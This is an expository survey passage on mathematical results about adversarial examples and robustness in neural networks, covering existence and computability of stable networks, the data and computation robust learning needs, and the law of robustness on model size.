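3. A network of a different size gives the right label everywhere within a small radius of every example.

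The perturbation in the proof subtracts δ from x₂ and moves x₁ by a much smaller amount. Subtracting δ causes the error, and varying the small movement of x₁ gives infinitely many successful attacks. If the vulnerable points already have x₂ = 0, the attacker moves only x₁, and the network is wrong right beside those points.

In the theorem, an answer is wrong if it differs from the true label of the changed input. x₁ moves only within the stripe, so the true label stays the same, and these are adversarial examples under the other definition too.

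Statement 2 covers every network of the given size, including untrained ones, so no loss function or training method can avoid the problem. Adversarial training can make such a network more stable only by making it less accurate. The theorem is therefore about what networks of a given size can represent. Training misses the stable network here because it searches only networks that are too small.

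### The attack is larger than the guaranteed radius

The stable network in the proof uses x₁ alone, so no change to x₂ affects it. Against changes to x₁, its guaranteed radius is

(p / Cn)⁴,

where n is the larger of the numbers of training and validation examples and C is a constant. With a million training examples, p = 0.1 and C left out, this is 10⁻²⁸. Standard computer arithmetic cannot even represent such a small change to a number like 0.1.

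The attack size ε, by contrast, can stay at 0.01 however many examples there are. The theorem therefore compares small networks under attacks of size 0.01 with a larger network whose guarantee covers arbitrary changes only up to size 10⁻²⁸. If ε were equally small, the attacks would have no practical meaning either.

The radius shrinks because a larger sample contains points from thinner stripes, where a smaller change to x₁ alters the true label. This shrinkage is a property of the constructed problem, and no choice of network could remove it.

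### How much data the theorem needs

The training and validation examples together must number at least

C · max( 1/p³, (qM)^(3/2) ).

The power 3/2 appears because thin stripes are rare in these distributions, so the number of different points grows only like the two-thirds power of the sample size. For a single attacked point (q = 1), the requirement is as follows:

| Hidden layers | Most pieces, M | Examples needed, leaving out C |
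|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 neurons | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 10 layers of 1,000 neurons | about 10³⁰ | about 10⁴⁵ |

The theorem does not state a value for C, but the conditions in its proof imply that C is about 4 million. Even the smaller network then needs about 4 trillion examples.

Many modern networks are larger than the second one in the table, and no dataset will ever contain 10⁴⁵ examples. The theorem therefore predicts no adversarial examples for such networks, though this does not make them stable. M is also only an upper limit on the number of pieces. A trained network may have far fewer, in which case it could fail on much less data. But the theorem gives no reason to think that today's image classifiers are fragile because they are too small.

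The theorem is also limited because it concerns the number of attacked points, not their share of the data. In this distribution, the 12,000 widest stripes hold 99% of the probability. Two ReLU neurons can switch the output from one label to the other, so a single hidden layer of 24,000 neurons can label all these stripes using x₁ alone. Its answers are correct for 99% of inputs, and no change to x₂ affects them, however large the dataset grows. The theorem still holds for this network because a large enough sample will include points from the remaining stripes.

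### Must a stable network grow with the data?

Liu and Hansen's result shows that a stable and accurate ReLU network can sometimes keep the same dimensions when the data changes. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that the dimensions must change with the data, which is true for their distributions but not in general. For a fixed ε, one network is correct at all points of a bounded region that are more than ε from the boundary, however many of them the dataset contains. The network has to grow only if new examples are closer and closer to the boundary, as they are in the stripes.

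Yang and colleagues found no sign of this in the images they measured. If image classes are separated by a fixed distance, one network of fixed size can be accurate and stable for datasets of any size. That network could still be enormous, and other theorems give lower bounds on the number of parameters that smooth fitting requires.

*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) gives a follow-up result that does not depend on size. It describes large families of distributions where a network with no training or validation errors can be highly unstable, so that almost any small change can fool it on nearly half the data. Stable networks with the same architecture exist for the same data, and they minimise the same loss. In infinitely many cases, the weights of a stable and an unstable network are arbitrarily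 close.

This comes closer to explaining how training could miss a stable network it could reach. If a stable network and an unstable one both have the lowest possible loss, minimizing the loss does not favor the stable one. But the existence of unstable solutions does not prove that gradient descent picks them over stable ones with the same loss.

### Networks that no algorithm can compute

Both groups connect their work with a question by the mathematician Steve Smale, who listed mathematical problems for the 21st century at Vladimir Arnold's request. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) quotes the 18th problem as "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Smale also called for models of computation that work with approximate inputs, since computers round most numbers.

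In the other main theorem of *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, the algorithm can read the coordinates of the training examples to any number of binary digits, but never exactly. It has to compute the training-set outputs of some network whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible. The theorem assumes that there are at least 3M training examples and that a loss of at most ε forces every output to be within ε̂ of its label, for some ε̂ below 1/2.

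Under these conditions, no randomised algorithm can guarantee success with probability above 1/2. For any such algorithm and any p below 1/2, there are training sets for which a suitable network exists, but the algorithm's answer is off by at least 1/4 − 3ε̂/4 with probability greater than p. For ε̂ = 0.1, the error is at least 0.175.

The proof uses the stripes again, with two versions of the training set. In one version δ is zero, so all the points lie on a line and any network of the given size has at least one output that is wrong by 1/2 or more. In the other version δ is positive but extremely small. A network can use x₂/δ to fit every label, so any network with nearly the lowest loss must have outputs within ε̂ of the labels. The correct outputs in the two versions therefore differ by at least 1/2 − ε̂ at some point.

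An algorithm that reads only finitely many digits of x₂ cannot distinguish zero from a small enough δ. If it is deterministic, it gives the same answer in both cases and must be substantially wrong in at least one. A coin toss between the two possible answers succeeds half the time. Faster computers and better ways of escaping local minima don't help, because the algorithm lacks information. If it could read x₂ exactly, it could check whether x₂ is zero, and the proof would fail.

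Every network in this construction is inaccurate or unstable, so the theorem doesn't prove that stable networks are uncomputable. When δ is zero, the networks mislabel some of their own training examples. When δ is positive, those with nearly the lowest loss fit the data, but moving x₂ by δ makes at least one output wrong. A program that ignores the data and prints the known labels succeeds unless δ is zero, in which case the task is to reproduce the outputs of a network that fits the data badly.

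*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) shows a related result, that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss for a particular small architecture. This result concerns the weights, so an algorithm might still approximate the function that the network computes. The paper also suggests, without proof, that networks on digital hardware may never completely overcome instability.

### The same problem in image reconstruction

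A medical scanner takes m measurements of an image with N unknown values, where m is smaller than N. Many images fit the measurements, so standard methods look for one that also has a small ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. One version of the problem is to minimise

λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂,

where x is the image, y the list of measurements, A the matrix that describes the scanner and λ a positive weight.

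Colbrook, Antun and Hansen published a theorem in 2022 about training networks to solve such problems. As in the theorem on classifiers, the algorithm can obtain A and the measurements to any precision, but not exactly. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, gives the statement. For any whole number K ≥ 3, there is a class of well-conditioned problems for which accurate and stable networks exist, but the possibility of computing them depends on the accuracy wanted:

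| Largest error allowed | Is there an algorithm that produces the network? |
|---|---|
| 10⁻ᴷ | No, and no randomised algorithm succeeds with probability above 1/2 |
| 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ | Yes, but there is no limit to the training data it may need |
| 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻²⁾ | Yes, with as little training data as one likes |

For example, with K = 3, an error of 0.1 is easy to achieve but an error of 0.001 is impossible. The result holds for every network architecture.

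Colbrook also ran a small numerical test with 19 measurements, 20 unknowns and 8,000 training samples. On problems designed to make an error of 0.1 unattainable, the outputs of two kinds of network were 0.30 and 0.26 from the true solution. Raising the precision of the inputs from 10 to 30 binary digits made almost no difference. On problems designed to make an error of 0.000001 unattainable, the errors were 0.000003 and 0.0000015, so such a barrier can also lie at an accuracy that few applications need.

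There is a positive result too. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen give an algorithm that builds stable networks called FIRENETs. It requires images that are nearly sparse, meaning that most of their entries in a suitable representation are close to zero, and a matrix A that satisfies a condition called the robust null space property. With a number of layers proportional to n, the error is at most of the order of

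δ + e⁻ⁿ,

where δ (unrelated to the δ in the stripes) covers the measurement noise and the image's departure from sparsity. Small disturbances of the measurements therefore cause only small errors. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on medical imaging, also cites FIRENET as an example of an accurate and stable network that researchers can actually obtain, while calling the training of such networks a difficult issue in general.

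The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* says that algorithms can compute stable and accurate networks "only in specific cases". The theorem proves that hard classes of problems exist, and the FIRENET result gives conditions under which the problem is solvable, but neither shows how common the hard cases are in practice. *Maths, Physics & Chemistry*, the researchers' own summary, adds that whether such a network can be computed depends on the accuracy required. The theorem concerns reconstructing images rather than labelling them, whereas a classifier can tolerate small errors in its two highest scores if there is a clear gap between them.

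### A barrier to which methods?

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić leave open the possibility of overcoming instability, but write that doing so will require a change of methodology. They write that no remedy exists within standard deep learning, by which they mean training with a fixed architecture. They think more data would not help and could make instability worse.

The weak point of this reading is the word "fixed", because engineers fix the architecture before training but can choose its size to suit the dataset. For any finite dataset from the stripes, one hidden layer with two neurons for each change of label is enough for a stable network. The change of methodology that the theorem requires could therefore simply be to use a larger network.

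A larger network can still fit the data with x₂/δ, so size alone does not solve the problem. The authors suggest that networks often become unstable in this way, by picking up a feature that predicts the label well but that a tiny change can destroy. Adversarial training with changes of size δ would penalise reliance on this feature. In a large enough network, the theorem no longer rules out success, but it doesn't show that training would succeed. The authors ask whether the stable networks of varying size are approximate solutions of robust optimisation problems, and whether efficient algorithms could solve those problems.

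## Proofs about the data and computation needed to learn

Even when a stable and accurate network exists, training may not find it. Bubeck and colleagues list four possible explanations for why every known method fails to produce robust classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Learning a robust classifier takes too much data.
3. The data would be enough, but the computation is intractable.
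4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The geometric theorems concern whether a robust classifier exists. Learning theory can test the explanations that finding one requires too much data or too much computation. If a robust classifier exists and neither is an obstacle, there must be an algorithm that can find one.

### A problem where robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two overlapping classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The learner is not given θ, whose length is about √d, so the signal in a typical coordinate has size about 1. σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

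One example (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning, because the linear classifier with weights w = yx is, with high probability, wrong on at most 1% of inputs. Averaging yx over n examples gives weights that withstand l-infinity changes of a fixed size ε if n is at least of the order of ε²√d. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has a robust error close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

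For example, suppose d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, every signal is +1 or −1, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5. Before the attack, inputs with label +1 have an average score of about 3,072.

| Examples averaged | Attack lowers the score by | Standard deviation of the score | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,050 | about 910 | about 98% |
| 8 | about 2,150 | about 380 | just under 1% |
| Unlimited | about 1,540 | about 220 | practically 0 |

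Trained on one example, the classifier is wrong on fewer than one unattacked input in a thousand, but the attack almost always succeeds. The weights contain the noise from the training example. This noise rarely causes errors on unattacked inputs, because it is independent of the noise in those inputs and the products of the two mostly cancel when summed. But the attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which grows with the noise in the weights. Averaging n examples reduces that noise to σ/√n. It has to fall to about 1/ε for the classifier to resist the attack, which takes about ε²σ² examples, or ε²√d when σ is of order d^(1/4).

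The lower bound for all algorithms has a different proof. After a few examples, the best guess for θ is the sample mean, shrunk strongly towards zero. If every coordinate of this guess is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guess from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The two classes then look identical given the training data. The attacker can compute this change from the training data alone, so it works against every classifier trained on them.

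At 3,072 dimensions this bound is weak. With σ = 4 and ε = 1, it proves that one example is too few but gives no useful bound for two. The square root of 3,072 is only about 55, and a few dozen examples are easy to get. If robust learning also took 55 times as many examples as ordinary learning for photographs, where ordinary learning takes tens of thousands, it would take millions, but the theorem does not establish that. Schmidt and colleagues did find a pattern consistent with a lack of data. An adversarially trained network withstood their attack on essentially all the CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of the test images.

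The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the signal slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, and can then learn from a single example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

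### How much more data can it take?

Bubeck and colleagues prove that relatively few examples suffice by ruling out candidates from a known list. Suppose the list has 2^3,072 candidates and one of them makes no errors under attack. A candidate that fails on at least 10% of inputs passes on n random examples with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. After about 20,300 examples, the chance that any such candidate has passed on all of them is below 1%. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but checking the candidates one by one would take exponential time.

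One measure of the size of an infinite class of classifiers is its VC dimension, the largest k for which members of the class can label some set of k inputs in all 2^k possible ways. For linear classifiers with an offset on inputs with 3,072 coordinates, it is 3,073. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by the acceptable error. Picking any member of the class that fits the examples is enough.

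A robust learner that must pick a classifier from the given class can fail completely. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed this with a class of VC dimension 1. The construction uses 3m inputs with label +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at m "holes", which lie in m different perturbation sets, and no two classifiers share a hole. The data come from 2m of the inputs, chosen so that some classifier has no holes in any of their perturbation sets.

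A learner that has seen m examples can pick a classifier with no holes near them. But the classifier's m holes must then be near the other inputs, at least half of which can also occur in the data. The learner cannot tell which ones can, so on average at least m/2 of the 2m inputs that can occur have a hole nearby, which gives a robust error of about 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every m into a single class for which no amount of data is enough.

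This failure affects only proper learners, which must return a member of the class. An improper learner may return a classifier outside the class, such as a majority vote of several members. In this example, a vote among any three of the classifiers has no holes, because no point is a hole for more than one of them. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for any perturbation set.

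However, their bound on the number of examples was high. It multiplies the VC dimension by the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. The dual dimension is the largest number of classifiers whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. For linear classifiers the two dimensions are similar, but when the VC dimension is 10, the dual dimension can be as high as 2,047. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) belongs to a line of work that sought simpler learners by comparing their error with that of the best classifier under slightly larger changes to the input.

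### The extra cost disappears in the worst case

Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that if some member of the class makes no errors under attack, the number of examples needed is at most of the order of

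( D + log(1/p) ) / r,

where D is the VC dimension, r the robust error one will accept and p the probability of failure. This is the same as for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri also matched the ordinary rate when no member of the class is perfect.

Both methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part includes any given example with probability 1/2. For each example, their proof considers the vote among only the classifiers that weren't trained on it. Suppose this vote can be fooled near q of the m examples, and fix one successful attack for each of those q examples. A classifier trained on an example always withstands the attack on it, so any classifier that the attack fools wasn't trained on that example.

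If a classifier makes at least q/5 of these errors, its errors therefore determine at least q/5 of the examples that it did not see. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets of the data contain none of those examples. But at least one subset in 16 gives a classifier with this many errors, and a class of VC dimension D can produce only about (eq/D)^D different patterns of errors. Together, these facts imply that q is at most 60D. A class of VC dimension 100 with 600,000 examples thus has an expected robust error of at most about 1%.

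The new bound is consistent with the Gaussian model. It compares worst cases over all data distributions, and in the worst case a linear classifier with 3,072 coordinates needs thousands of examples even for ordinary learning. The Gaussian clouds are unusually easy to learn, and requiring robustness removes part of that advantage.

The bound also doesn't cover computation. Each classifier in the vote must make the fewest possible errors under attack on its training data, which adversarial training achieves only approximately. Montasser proved that the number of such training runs must sometimes be as large as the dual VC dimension. For a class with a dual VC dimension of 2,047, a learner limited to 2,046 runs can fail however many examples it has. The VC dimension of a ReLU network generally exceeds its number of weights, so the bound guarantees nothing for a network with millions of weights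 trained on 50,000 photographs.

### Robust rules that are too hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a problem where the data are sufficient but the computation is infeasible. Their result covers statistical query algorithms, which choose a function and receive its approximate average over each class, without access to individual examples. Most known learning methods, including gradient descent, work roughly this way.

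The inputs have d coordinates and are close to standard normal in every direction except k hidden ones. Along the hidden directions, the two classes follow different distributions, A and B, whose averages are nearly indistinguishable. For example, let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let B be 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal number, but every value of A is at least 0.73 away from every value of B. With k hidden directions, the classes are at least 0.73√k apart, so anyone who knows the directions can classify robustly.

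A learner that does not know them must look for a difference in the fourth moments. With 3,072 coordinates there are nearly four trillion of these, a large but still polynomial number. Bubeck and colleagues therefore used distributions that match many more moments, and added a little normal noise. They proved that robust learning then takes exponentially many queries, even if the answers are extremely precise. Their argument about lists of candidates still applies, so a learner with unlimited time needs only a number of examples proportional to d.

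Finally, the construction adds one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. This coordinate makes ordinary learning trivial, but an attacker who can change inputs by ρ can erase the difference, so a robust learner still has to find the hidden directions.

Proofs about statistical queries do not cover every algorithm, so later papers used cryptography. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) made one class random bit strings and the other the outputs of a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a longer string. Efficient algorithms cannot tell the two classes apart without a secret key.

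A robust classifier exists because few strings are outputs of the generator. Suppose the seeds have 500 bits, the strings have 1,000, and an attacker may flip 50. The classifier answers "generator" if a string is within 50 flips of some output. It can err only on a random string that was within 100 flips of an output before the attack, and fewer than one in a billion random strings are that close. Again, adding one bit that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

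Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this example. The key only helps to recognise unaltered outputs, so the known efficient classifier tolerates only a constant number of flipped bits. They fixed this with error-correcting codes, which let the classifier undo the flips before using the key. Assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), they constructed problems where an efficient classifier withstands flips in an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find a robust classifier that is noticeably better than chance. They also constructed problems where robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run.

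Degwekar and colleagues doubt that anything like this happens with photographs. They proved that a problem yields a one-way function if it has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense of "hard". They would be very surprised if classifying images gave rise to cryptography, and suggest that for natural tasks we may just not have found the right algorithm. The argument is reasonable but limited, because their definition of "hard" requires a single efficient attacker to defeat every efficient learner. A task could be intractable in a weaker sense without producing any cryptography.

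### An efficient robust learner for Gaussian data

A result from November 2026 is more encouraging. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, assume that the inputs are standard normal, which excludes problems where the robust rule is hidden in the distribution of the inputs. They compare the learner with the best classifier for which the probability of landing within l2 distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr, for every r. The learner's error is at most e above that classifier's, and the probability of landing within the chosen distance r of its own boundary is at most a constant times Kr. If Kr is at most of order e, the running time is about

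d^(K²/e²),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the best known time for learning these classifiers without robustness.

The method avoids the search for attacks that adversarial training relies on. It fits a polynomial Q(x, a), where the additional variable a represents a distance. Q(x, 0) approximates the label, and Q(x, r) should be an upper limit on the values of Q(·, 0) within distance r of x. For this it is enough that Q rises at least as fast with a as it can change with x:

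‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Q then never decreases when we move from a nearby point x + z to x while raising a from 0 to r. Negative values of a give a lower limit in the same way. The algorithm enforces the condition only approximately and on average, then smooths the polynomial to get reliable limits. It needs no labels for the distances.

"Efficient" is a loose term here. A single flat boundary has K = 1, and with e = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, which gives more than 10³⁴⁸ steps for 3,072 coordinates. The theorem shows that robustness adds little to the computation needed to learn in this setting, but that computation is impractical with or without it.

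### Accuracy at every point

A group in Vienna studied a stricter goal, a network whose output is nearly correct on every possible input. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, assume that the true function is itself a ReLU network of known dimensions. The learner can ask for its exact value at any m points of the d-dimensional unit cube. If the network has L layers of at most 3d neurons and no weight exceeds c, an error below 1/1,024 everywhere requires at least

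2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

points. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although such a network has only about 11,000 parameters. By contrast, Berner and Grohs, in *Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms*, point out that 15,000 samples determine a polynomial with 15,000 coefficients exactly.

The proof uses networks whose output is zero except for a spike in one tiny cube. Dividing each coordinate into just ten intervals splits a 15-dimensional cube into 10¹⁵ smaller ones. A learner with fewer samples than that misses some of them, so it cannot distinguish a function with a spike in a missed cube from one that is zero everywhere. More layers allow taller spikes, because the weights multiply from layer to layer. Choosing the sample points cleverly or using randomness does not remove this limit.

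If only the average squared error matters, a number of samples polynomial in d is enough, because a narrow spike hardly affects the average. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) covers the range between these goals with Lᵖ norms, which give large errors more weight as p increases. It proves that for neural operators, which are networks whose inputs are whole functions, the error can shrink at a rate of at most order 1/p in the number of samples. At a rate of exactly 1/p, halving the error takes 4 times as many samples for p = 2 and 1,024 times as many for p = 10.

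Berner and Grohs present the Vienna result as a practically relevant bound on the data needed to prevent adversarial examples completely, "on the whole domain". That requirement is much stronger than robustness on typical data. An attacker who starts from a photograph can reach only nearby inputs, so a spike elsewhere in the cube does not matter. A classifier also does not need scores accurate to 1/1,024 if its top two scores are far apart.

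The spikes are also part of the true function, not errors introduced by the learner. A learner that misses a spike and outputs zero everywhere is more stable than the true function. Faint changes to a photograph do not alter its true label, so the true function for photographs should have no such spikes near the data.

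## Proofs about the size of model needed

A network with too few parameters, the weights that training adjusts, may be unable to fit its training examples smoothly, whatever the training method. The best-known proof of this is in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke showed that fitting n noisy examples smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of the inputs.

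### The law of robustness

The inputs x are scaled so that their typical length is 1, and the labels y are numbers between −1 and 1. The labels are noisy, so two identical inputs can have different labels, and σ² is the average variance of y for a given x. Even the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of σ². A model whose average squared error on the training examples is σ² − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, must therefore have memorised some of the noise.

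The law states that, with high probability, every model with p parameters that fits the data this well has a Lipschitz constant of at least

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The weights must not be astronomically large, and the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of a random input is nearly constant:

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ).

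Here c depends on the data distribution, and is 1 for normal data of typical length 1.

To see why the law holds, suppose that a coin toss sets each label to +1 or −1, and that f is a function chosen before seeing the data. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so f must differ from its average by at least 1 to fit an example with that label. With d = 3,072 and L = 10, this happens on fewer than one input in two million. Among 50,000 examples, about 25,000 have that label, and the chance that f fits all of them is at most about 10^−159,000.

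The more functions a model class contains, the more likely it is that at least one succeeds. If each of the p parameters can take 1,000 values, the class contains 10^(3p) functions, and it needs at least about 53,000 parameters to have a realistic chance of containing one that succeeds. For L = 1, the same calculation gives 5.6 million. Making the function ten times smoother takes about a hundred times as many parameters, in line with the formula.

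Real labels are mostly signal, with some noise. For such labels, Bubeck and Sellke prove that if a model's training error is below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. They then bound this correlation in the same way.

### CIFAR-10 with 3,072 dimensions or 20

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so nd is about 150 million. If the images really vary in only 20 independent ways, and we may use that number instead, nd is one million. With ε/σ and all the constants set to 1, the law gives these lower bounds on L:

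| Parameters | d = 3,072 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 150 million | 1.0 | 0.08 |

Two random inputs of length 1 are about 1.4 apart, so any function that gives them the labels +1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4, whatever the size of the network. A lower bound smaller than that adds no information. A network with 10 million parameters is therefore much too small to be smooth if the relevant dimension is 3,072, but has ten times as many parameters as required if the dimension is 20.

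Bubeck and Sellke expect the smaller, effective dimension to be what matters, and the law provably holds with the intrinsic dimension for surfaces that are curved enough. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet's millions of photographs. But these numbers may be too low, because data on a small surface concentrate more. A d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r². With r = 0.3, a dimension of 20 is equivalent to 222, which raises nd for CIFAR-10 to 11 million.

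The conclusion about ImageNet depends on this choice. Bubeck and Sellke took an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels and concluded that a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they raised the possibility that there were no robust ImageNet models yet because nobody had trained a large enough one. With an effective dimension of 40, an estimate they also cite, nd is about 560 million, and some of those networks were already large enough. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) write in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that networks with 10 to 100 million parameters can fit ImageNet robustly.

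For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives an estimate of roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, which seems right because the experiments used a different norm and the range for the dimension is wide.

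The constants are another reason I would not read nd as a threshold. The coin-toss calculation gave 5.6 million parameters for L = 1, while nd is about 150 million. The general theorem guarantees a much smaller minimum, because its version with explicit constants divides nd by 10,000. For CIFAR-10 with 1,000 values per parameter, that minimum is about 2,200 parameters. The law describes how the required size grows with n and d.

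### What the law leaves open

The law is a lower bound on steepness, so it does not imply that a large model is smooth, let alone robust. Bubeck and Sellke do show that about nd parameters can be enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart, so one can put a smooth bump around each training point, as high as its label:

f(x) = y₁ · g(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ · g(‖x − xₙ‖),

where g falls from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of order 1. But a new random point is about 1.4 away from every training point, so f is 0 there. The function is smooth and fits the data perfectly, yet it has learned nothing.

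The law also requires label noise. Without noise, a small class may contain a smooth function that is right everywhere. Liu and Hansen's stable networks of fixed size are consistent with the law because they match the true labels and need not reproduce wrong ones. Real datasets do contain some noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. Even with noise, the law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point this out themselves and cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

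The Lipschitz constant L is also an imperfect measure of robust accuracy. It is the function's steepest slope anywhere, including where there are no data. A function can fit noisy data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so a large L does not imply that typical inputs have adversarial examples.

The limit on the size of the weights matters less in practice. Without it, a model with a single parameter could fit anything, because a number with unlimited digits could encode a position in a list of all smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with huge weights that violates the law of robustness in this way. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with weights of any size if their activation function is continuous and piecewise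 linear, like ReLU. A smooth fit then takes roughly one neuron per example.

### Data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption of isoperimetry. For any distribution on a ball of radius 1, in any norm, they proved that a model below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

ε · √(n/p).

The bound no longer has the factor √d, so it doesn't rule out a smooth fit once p is about n, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues suggest that this moderate size may be enough for some data, but they stress that their condition is necessary, not sufficient.

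This version excludes very little, because the bound exceeds 1 only if p is well below n, and a class that small can hardly ever fit the noise, however steep its functions are. Von Berg and colleagues make a general argument of this kind and conclude that some restriction on the data is unavoidable.

Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order ε · n^(1/d) on how steep the function must be, for models of any size. More examples in the same ball lie closer together, so a function that fits their noise has to be steeper. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004 if d is 3,072 and 1.7 if d is 20. The bound also includes division by a constant of several hundred, which makes it too small to be useful.

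Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, treats a case between these results. Isoperimetry requires large deviations to be as rare as for a normal distribution. Peter allows them to be as common as for an exponential distribution, and the original bound still holds as long as the model class is not much larger than the dataset. For larger classes the bound is multiplied by about √(n/p), and for some distributions this loss is unavoidable. The weaker bound requires only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit, which for CIFAR-10 is 2.8 million instead of 150 million. The model size needed for photographs therefore depends on both their dimension and how strongly they concentrate, and nobody has measured either well.

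### From slopes to margins

Rescaling a classifier's score changes its Lipschitz constant but not its answers. Von Berg and colleagues therefore proved a law for class stability, the average margin over the data, rather than the Lipschitz constant.

Their law covers finite classes of classifiers, such as networks whose weights have limited precision. Let p be the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is about 22 for each 32-bit weight, and suppose p is at least n. If a classifier's training error is at least ε below the lowest true error in the class, its class stability is at most of the order of

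(1/ε) · √( p/(nd) ).

If we ignore constants, p = n allows an average margin of about 0.02 of an input's typical length for CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072. An average margin comparable to that length requires p to be about nd.

The proof does not carry over directly to continuous weights. For example, if the score is w · tanh(x) and w is the only parameter, changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 barely changes the score but reverses nearly every answer, so a short list of similar classifiers cannot cover the class. For continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues instead limit the average of |g(x)|/L, which they call normalised co-stability. It is never larger than class stability, so a limit on it does not limit the true margins, only how much robustness a Lipschitz constant could prove.

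They also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, 128 to 2,048 neurons wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the networks classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. On CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was only around 50%, average margins grew with width and then levelled off. The eight-layer networks in this comparison had about 1 to 36 million parameters, all well below nd. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend.

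In the first MNIST experiment, wider eight-layer networks were less stable. The narrow ones had trained for longer, which increases margins, because they needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy and the widest needed only two. When all of them trained for seven passes, stability rose with width again. In a test with artificial, normally distributed data in 784 dimensions, increasing the variance, which weakens the concentration, eventually made the widest networks less stable.

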